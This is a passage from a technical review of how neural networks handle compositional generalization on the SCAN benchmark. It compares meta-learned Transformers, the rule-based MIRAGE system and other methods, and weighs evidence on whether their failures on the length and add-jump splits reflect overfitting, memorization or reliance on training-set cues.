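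The most detailed tests come from *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026). Their copy of the MLC Transformer scored 95.2% on 2,000 new phrases from Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes. But on episode 133, it scored between 37% and 42%, as did an LSTM and the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released. Most episodes were easier, partly because they contained little that was structurally new. In 178 of the 200 grammars, the three function words followed a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in meta-training.

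Accuracy also fell with length, even at lengths the network was trained on, from 98.4% for two-word phrases to 64.5% for eight-word phrases. Meta-training included no outputs longer than eight symbols. When Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight symbols of a longer correct output, the Transformer and the LSTM each assigned a probability of at least 0.98 to stopping there. Ordinary Transformers have the same stopping problem on SCAN's length split.

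Another experiment used two invented words that work like SCAN's "after" and "and". One reverses the order of its two phrases, and the other keeps it. The Transformer could translate a phrase with three reversing words, but it failed when the order-keeping word came between two reversing words:

| Pattern | Both parts correct when asked separately | Whole phrase correct |
|---|---|---|
| reverse, keep, reverse | 98.8% | 0% |
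| keep, reverse, keep | 100% | 2.6% |

In the first pattern, the Transformer usually answered as if all three words were reversing words. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the model recombines familiar structures instead of learning rules it can apply to one another.

Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper anticipates part of this criticism by predicting success only when a new episode resembles those in meta-training. That accounts for the failures on longer outputs and unfamiliar kinds of rules, but not for the two patterns in the table, where the rules and lengths were both within the range used in meta-training.

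Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their networks only once, but one of Lake and Baroni's released networks failed on the same two patterns. Willkomm and colleagues used SCAN only to check their copy of an earlier meta-trained LSTM, so their results don't challenge Lake and Baroni's SCAN scores. Those scores show that a Transformer can learn through practice to use a familiar structure with new words, but they are weaker evidence that the network learned a general rule.

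### One rewriting step at a time

A network that translates both parts of a phrase correctly could translate the whole if something passed the first answer to the second step. Noviello and colleagues' system, MIRAGE, does this by combining a 1.19-million-parameter Transformer with ordinary program code that stores the grammar's rules and tracks intermediate results.

The Transformer trains on an endless supply of random grammars and never on SCAN commands. Each training input contains a grammar's rules, each with a priority number, and an expression with at most two levels of structure. The correct output marks which rule applies to which words at the deepest level. The Transformer therefore learns to take one step under any set of rules rather than produce a complete translation.

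For SCAN, the program supplies the SCAN rules and replaces the words with neutral symbols. With "jump around left thrice and walk", the process is roughly as follows:

1. The Transformer marks "jump around left" as the phrase to resolve first. The program replaces it with a single symbol, A, and records what A stands for.
2. The command is now "A thrice and walk". The Transformer marks "A thrice", which the program replaces with B.
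3. The Transformer marks "B and walk", and the program replaces it with C.
4. No rules remain to apply, so the program expands C into B and "walk", B into three copies of A, and A into LTURN JUMP four times over. With WALK at the end, this gives 25 actions.

The design avoids both difficulties of the length split. The Transformer never has to generate the 25 actions or predict where they end, and it never has to process "jump around left thrice" as an unfamiliar phrase, because by the second step the phrase is just "A thrice".

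MIRAGE scored 99.59% on all of SCAN, and between 99.35% and 99.65% on the random, length, add-jump and "opposite right" splits. The scores are similar because the same Transformer, with the same rules, handles every split. As with prompting, the split determines only which commands are tested.

Noviello and colleagues then changed parts of the system to see which ones it needed:

- **No priorities.** Accuracy on all of SCAN fell to 71.92%. When several rules could apply, the Transformer often chose the wrong one.
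- **Wrong rules.** They altered every rule by one or two positions, so that it expected the wrong number of phrases before or after its word. Accuracy fell to 0.065%, or about 14 of the 20,910 commands.
- **A single pass.** They could not train a Transformer to break down a whole expression at once, even when the training expressions had only two levels. They report no score for this version.
- **Deeper training examples.** Transformers that trained on expressions of any depth usually peaked below 50% on SCAN, and larger ones tended to do worse. Noviello and colleagues have no firm explanation.

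They interpret the second result to mean that even small errors in the grammar make the system fail. But each SCAN rule takes at most two phrases, so changing one or two positions makes a rule completely wrong, and the experiment changed every rule. The result confirms that the system depends on its rules, but it doesn't show how well MIRAGE would perform with one minor mistake in them.

The single-pass version's failure is more relevant to ordinary Transformers, which also have to translate the whole command at once. But a failure to train one kind of network is weak evidence that no such network could learn the task. Jiang and Bansal's Transformer with counters solved the length split in one pass after training on SCAN with extra information about each repetition.

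MIRAGE's success also does not show that a Transformer can infer SCAN's rules from its training set. Noviello and colleagues describe two separate methods for extracting rules from examples, and neither uses a Transformer. One compares pairs of examples to find shared patterns, but it assumes that some examples show each rule by itself. It also learns the priorities from examples of single rewriting steps, which SCAN does not contain. The other tries possible rules and keeps those that improve its translations. Noviello and colleagues say the system's high scores hold "given a complete grammar".

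That grammar may contain the phrases that a template split withholds. Noviello and colleagues give "opposite left" as an example of a single symbol with its own rule. If they treat "opposite right" the same way, its meaning is already in the rules that the Transformer receives.

### What the successful systems have in common

T5 and MLC solve add-jump because their training covers more varied uses of words, but both produce the whole output in one pass and fail on the length split. The systems that do well on the length split use intermediate results or are trained on them. Least-to-most prompting and MIRAGE translate a phrase once and then treat the result as a unit, while Jiang and Bansal's counters mark where each repetition ends. Lee's near-perfect score came from a version of the task with written intermediate steps.

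MIRAGE's rule library, which provides explicit rules without such steps, raised an ordinary Transformer's score on the length split by only about two points.

In most of these systems, people who already knew the grammar supplied the steps or the rules. Two systems from 2020 came closer to finding these on their own, and both scored 100% on add-jump, "(verb) around right" and length. Furrer and colleagues explain that one, Nye and colleagues' system, learns through meta-training to write out a grammar equivalent to SCAN's. That meta-training requires someone to provide a family of similar grammars.

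The other, LANE, by Liu and colleagues, needs no such family. One module finds a translatable phrase and replaces it with a variable, and the other translates the phrase and stores the result in memory. LANE is not a Transformer, and it trains by reinforcement learning on examples in a planned order. Its perfect score on the length split indicates that a learner built to use variables can solve the split with the information in the commands and actions.

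## Is it overfitting or memorisation?

Noviello and colleagues infer "significant overfitting" from the plain Transformer's scores alone, but a low test score can have other causes. For example, Lake and Baroni's simple recurrent networks without attention scored under 1.5% on the random split. Their accuracy on the training commands was just as low, so they had failed to learn the training set rather than overfitted it.

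"Overfitting" and "memorization" can refer to at least four claims about SCAN, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | The network stores training commands with their outputs | It fails on nearly all new commands, even familiar kinds |
| In-distribution gap | The network does better on its training commands than on unseen ones drawn in the same way | A comparison of the two accuracies |
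| Training-set cues | The network relies on something that predicts the answer only in the training set, such as output position | The failures disappear when researchers remove the cue |
| Unintended rule | The network learns a general rule that fits every training pair but differs from SCAN's | Its errors follow the other rule |

A small arithmetic experiment shows how these claims can come apart. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, used four symbols that meant "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". Each input had a number followed by two symbols, which the Transformer had to apply in order. The researchers deliberately gave one pair a wrong answer, so that subtracting 2 and then 8 from *x* gave *x* − 6 instead of *x* − 10. They left the reverse order out of training. The network's behavior depended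 on the size of its random starting weights:

- With small weights, it learned the four operations separately and answered *x* − 10 for the reverse order.
- With larger weights, it treated the two orders as the same and answered *x* − 6.
- With still larger weights, it stored individual examples and did poorly even on familiar pairs of symbols with new numbers.

Only the last network fits the claim about stored pairs. The one that answered *x* − 6 had learned an unintended rule and applied it correctly to new numbers. Zhang and colleagues call that solution "memory-based" too, so "memorization" can refer to very different behavior even within one paper.

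### Stored pairs and stored phrases

A network that only stored pairs would score zero on SCAN's random split, because none of the test commands occur in training. Smaller training sets are a harder test. Lake and Baroni trained their LSTM on different shares of the commands but always showed it 100,000 examples, counting repeats, so with 1% of the commands it saw each one almost 500 times.

The closest Transformer equivalent comes from the ten-layer, decoder-only networks in *Adversarial Concept Search*. The table gives the percentage of new commands that the widest of those networks translated correctly.

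| Share of commands in training | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 5 | – |
| 2% | about 54 | – |
| 4% | about 93 | 79.1 |
| 16% | – | 98.5 |
| 80% | 99.7 | 99.9 |

The LSTM's 5% score is close to what it would get just by memorising its training pairs. But when trained on 4% of the commands, both networks translate most unseen commands, so they must have learned something reusable.

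A similar experiment on the add-jump split supports the same conclusion. Lake and Baroni added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested their best network for this split on new ones. It scored 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The test set has thousands of "jump" commands, so the network can't have succeeded by memorising the 32 added ones. Lake and Baroni still see the gradual rise as evidence that the network didn't learn a systematic rule, because such a rule should take effect all at once.

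A weaker form of memorization is harder to rule out. SCAN has only 102 phrases without a connective, such as "jump around left twice". A learner could store the output of each phrase in its training set and learn only how "and" and "after" join two phrases. It would then translate a test command only if it had stored every phrase in that command. The middle column below gives this learner's scores, calculated from the grammar. The last column gives the range of average scores for plain Transformers, including T5-small trained from scratch.

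| Split | Stored phrases (%) | Plain Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 99.85–100 |
| Length | 19.8 | 0–19.4 |
| Add-jump | 4.2 | 0.4–3.4 |
| Add "turn left" | 32.9 | 45.7–99.6 |
| "jump around right" | 0 | 100 |
| "(verb) right" | 0 | 44.6–92.0 |
| "(verb) opposite right" | 0 | 3.0–30.5 |
| "(verb) around right" | 0 | 5.3–97.6 |

Stored phrases could explain the scores on the random, length and add-jump splits. They can't explain the score on the "jump around right" split, so Transformers must do more than recall phrases, at least when the training data include close substitutes. A score of exactly 19.8% on the length split wouldn't prove that a model stores phrases either, because any learner that can't build the missing "thrice" phrases would get the same score.

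### Unseen commands of a familiar kind

The standard sign of overfitting is a gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution. To check for this gap in a network trained on the length split, researchers need to test that network on short commands it hasn't seen. The random-split score doesn't measure this gap, because it comes from a different network that trained on both short and long commands.

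The standard files don't allow this test, so researchers have to set aside some training commands for it. The length split's training set contains every command with at most 22 actions, so none of those commands are left to test. Likewise, the training set for "(verb) around right" contains every command in its version of the language except those with the held-out pattern.

Csordás and colleagues did this for a length cutoff of 26 actions. They trained on 16,458 commands, held out 1,828 others of the same lengths, and used the 2,624 commands that require more than 26 actions as the main test. The table gives average percentages over five runs.

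| Network | Unseen commands, up to 26 actions | Longer commands |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, absolute encoding | 100 | 30 |
| Universal, absolute encoding | 100 | 21 |
| Standard, relative encoding | 100 | 72 |
| Universal, relative encoding | 100 | 100 |

None of the four networks has a gap between training and in-distribution test performance, so textbook overfitting can't explain why three of them fail on longer commands. This is probably also true at the usual cutoff of 22, where the training set is about as large and covers short commands just as fully, but that cutoff wasn't tested.

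Transformers can overfit SCAN in the usual sense when they have little training data. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained Transformers with three encoder layers and three decoder layers on 2,048 randomly chosen commands. With strong weight decay, 12 of 13 runs eventually translated at least 98% of the test commands correctly. Xu describes this as grokking, in which a network first fits its training set and only much later generalizes. The delay ranged from about 1,700 to 115,000 training steps. Three comparison networks trained without weight decay never reached 98%.

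It is unclear which commands Xu used. The paper describes SCAN as having about 14,000 commands of at most eight words, with outputs of at most 13 actions. The full language has 20,910 commands of up to nine words, with outputs of up to 48 actions. The grammar generates 11,934 commands within Xu's limits, which matches neither the 14,000 described nor the total of about 11,000 in the paper's training and test sets.

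If the stated limits are right, the data contained no phrases like "jump around left twice", which takes 16 actions, so the task was probably easier than the full random split. The result still shows that a Transformer can fit a small sample of SCAN without generalizing well, and that weight decay can correct this. The standard random split has about eight times as many training commands, and plain Transformers trained on it reach nearly 100% on the test set.

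### When stopping early makes results worse

Early stopping is a common remedy for overfitting. Researchers regularly test the network on a validation set of held-out examples like those it trains on, and stop training when the results no longer improve. If overfitting caused the failures on new combinations, early stopping should reduce them.

On COGS, the dataset of English sentences and logical formulas, early stopping lowered accuracy on new combinations. The dataset's creators used it and reported 35%. When Csordás and colleagues turned it off in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. With a fixed learning rate and other changes to the training setup, accuracy reached 81%.

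Early stopping failed because the validation set was too easy. The networks soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on it, while their accuracy on new combinations was still rising. In some cases the selected network was less than half as accurate on new combinations as it would have been with more training.

Researchers could also have misread the test loss. Loss is lower when a network gives more probability to the correct output, so rising loss on a test set usually suggests overfitting. On COGS and CFQ, a dataset of questions and database queries, the loss and the accuracy on new combinations both rose during training. Csordás and colleagues examined individual CFQ examples and found that the loss fell on those the network got right at some point in training, but rose much more on those it never got right. The network was becoming more confident in its mistakes while also getting more answers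 right.

These results show that longer training can help with new combinations, but not that it would solve SCAN's hard splits. Early stopping hasn't solved them either. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) followed Bastings and colleagues in using 20% of the training commands for validation. The two papers' main recurrent networks scored only 15.2% and 18.1% on the length split.

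SCAN also lacks a validation set for its hard splits. Researchers who choose their settings on the test set risk overfitting them to it, a problem separate from the network's own behaviour. Csordás and colleagues recommend separate validation and test sets for each kind of generalization, with the test set designed to be harder.

### Weight decay and network size

The add-jump experiment in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* is the most direct test of regularization, meaning any method that discourages overfitting. It used a two-layer Transformer trained for 12,000 steps. The model's vectors had only 32 numbers, because a wider model fit the training set too quickly for the timing of weight decay to matter. Token accuracy is the share of individual output tokens that are correct, so partly correct outputs get some credit.

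| Weight decay | Final token accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0 |
| First quarter of training | 0.57 | 0 |
| Middle half of training | 0.55 | 0 |
| Throughout | 0.57 | 0 |

Without weight decay, token accuracy peaked near 0.60 around step 4,000 and then fell to 0.49, which is a typical sign of overfitting. All three weight-decay schedules ended well above 0.49. But exact match stayed at zero even at the peak, so the solution was already bad before overfitting made it worse. Reducing overfitting did not produce a good solution.

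Weight decay can help much more on other tasks. In one task from the same study, each of eight symbols stood for a fixed reordering of 16 items, and the network had to apply two reorderings in sequence. On pairs of symbols left out of training, accuracy was 15% without weight decay and 91% with it. On add-jump, the network did not learn SCAN's rules under any schedule, although Patel and colleagues showed that a Transformer can fit the same data and pass the test.

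The study defines memorization as fitting the training set but failing on new combinations. By that definition, every network that fits SCAN's training data and fails a hard split has memorized, so the term describes this result but doesn't explain it.

Network size gives mixed evidence of overfitting. Lake and Baroni got their best length-split score from a network with one layer of 50 units and heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Their best network on the random split had two layers of 200 units and no dropout. We would expect this if larger networks overfit more, but the smaller network also had attention, which may have helped.

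Larger Transformers do not consistently do worse on SCAN. Those that Shaw and colleagues trained on the length split tended to do slightly worse as they got deeper, while those of Ontañón and colleagues did better with more layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) measured storage on random binary sequences, where no rule can help, and found that capacity grows mainly with the number of parameters. So if storage were the main cause of the failures on SCAN, we might expect larger networks to do consistently worse.

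### The case for overfitting

The best argument for calling the failures overfitting is that the model relies on cues specific to the training set. Csordás and colleagues say that the model's decision to stop "overfits" to the output positions in the training set. Their evidence is that relative position encoding, which removes the position cue, also removes the stopping problem at high length cutoffs.

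Recent work on language models supports a similar reading. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With weight decay, performance peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and the peak was 55% higher on a set of long-text tasks, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its maximum.

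Dropout greatly reduced this decline, particularly in a version that kept the average and spread of the network's internal values the same in training and testing. Vasylenko and colleagues call the problem "length-based overfitting". Their result also shows that a remedy for one kind of overfitting can worsen another. Weight decay helped Xu's networks generalize to commands of familiar lengths but made them worse at unfamiliar ones.

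The comparison with SCAN is limited because the language models had to handle longer inputs, while SCAN's length split requires longer outputs and phrases that never occur in training. Ordinary dropout doesn't solve the stopping problem. Csordás and colleagues used it in all their networks, and those with absolute positional encoding still failed.

Russin and colleagues argue that networks fail add-jump because they "memorized biases that do indeed exist in the training set". The training set never shows "jump" with a modifier, so it would be reasonable to infer that "jump twice" isn't a valid command. A network has to ignore this pattern in the training data to pass the test.

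They tested a recurrent network that makes this pattern harder to learn. One part gives each word a meaning without using its neighbors. Another part uses the whole command to select which word to translate next. Over 25 runs on add-jump, the network's median score was 91.0% and its mean 78.4%. It did worse when neighboring words could affect the meanings. This supports the idea that ordinary networks tie the meaning of "jump" too closely to the one context where it appears in training.

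More data of the same kind reduces textbook overfitting, but it would not remove these biases, which come from how the training commands were selected. A larger training set selected in the same way would still not contain "jump twice" or, in the length split, any output of more than 22 actions.

### Judging each claim

The evidence differs between the length and template splits:

| Claim | Length split | Template splits |
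|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | Very unlikely, given perfect scores on unseen commands at a cutoff of 26 | Unlikely, since "jump around right" requires new phrases |
| In-distribution gap | None at a cutoff of 26 | No direct test |
| Training-set cues | Well supported for stopping | Plausible for word combinations, such as "around" always preceding "left" |
| Unintended rule | The data allow it, but nobody has identified the rule | The same |

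Output position is a real cue on the length split, but it explains only part of the failure, because removing it doesn't teach the network to build the missing "thrice" phrases.

The held-out phrases in the template splits don't require unusually long outputs, so position is an unlikely cause of failure. In the "(verb) around right" split, a network might rely on "left" always following "around" in the training data. When Loula and colleagues added "look around right" to that data, they removed this misleading pattern and supplied the missing information at the same time, so we can't tell from their LSTM's improvement which change mattered.

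The claim that the network learns an unintended rule is almost certainly true in a weak sense, because a network that fits its whole training set but gives wrong answers on the test set must have learned some function other than SCAN's. The published errors, such as the LSTM's mixture of right and left turns for "walk around right", are weak evidence for the stronger claim that this function is a simple alternative rule. Comparable errors from Transformers would be better evidence.

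Noviello and colleagues are therefore right about overfitting if they mean reliance on cues such as output position. Their scores don't show textbook overfitting or memorised commands. Their claim that the Transformer failed to learn "any generalizable notion of composition" goes too far, because plain Transformers can join familiar phrases into thousands of new commands and can combine "jump" with "around right" after training on other verbs with that phrase.
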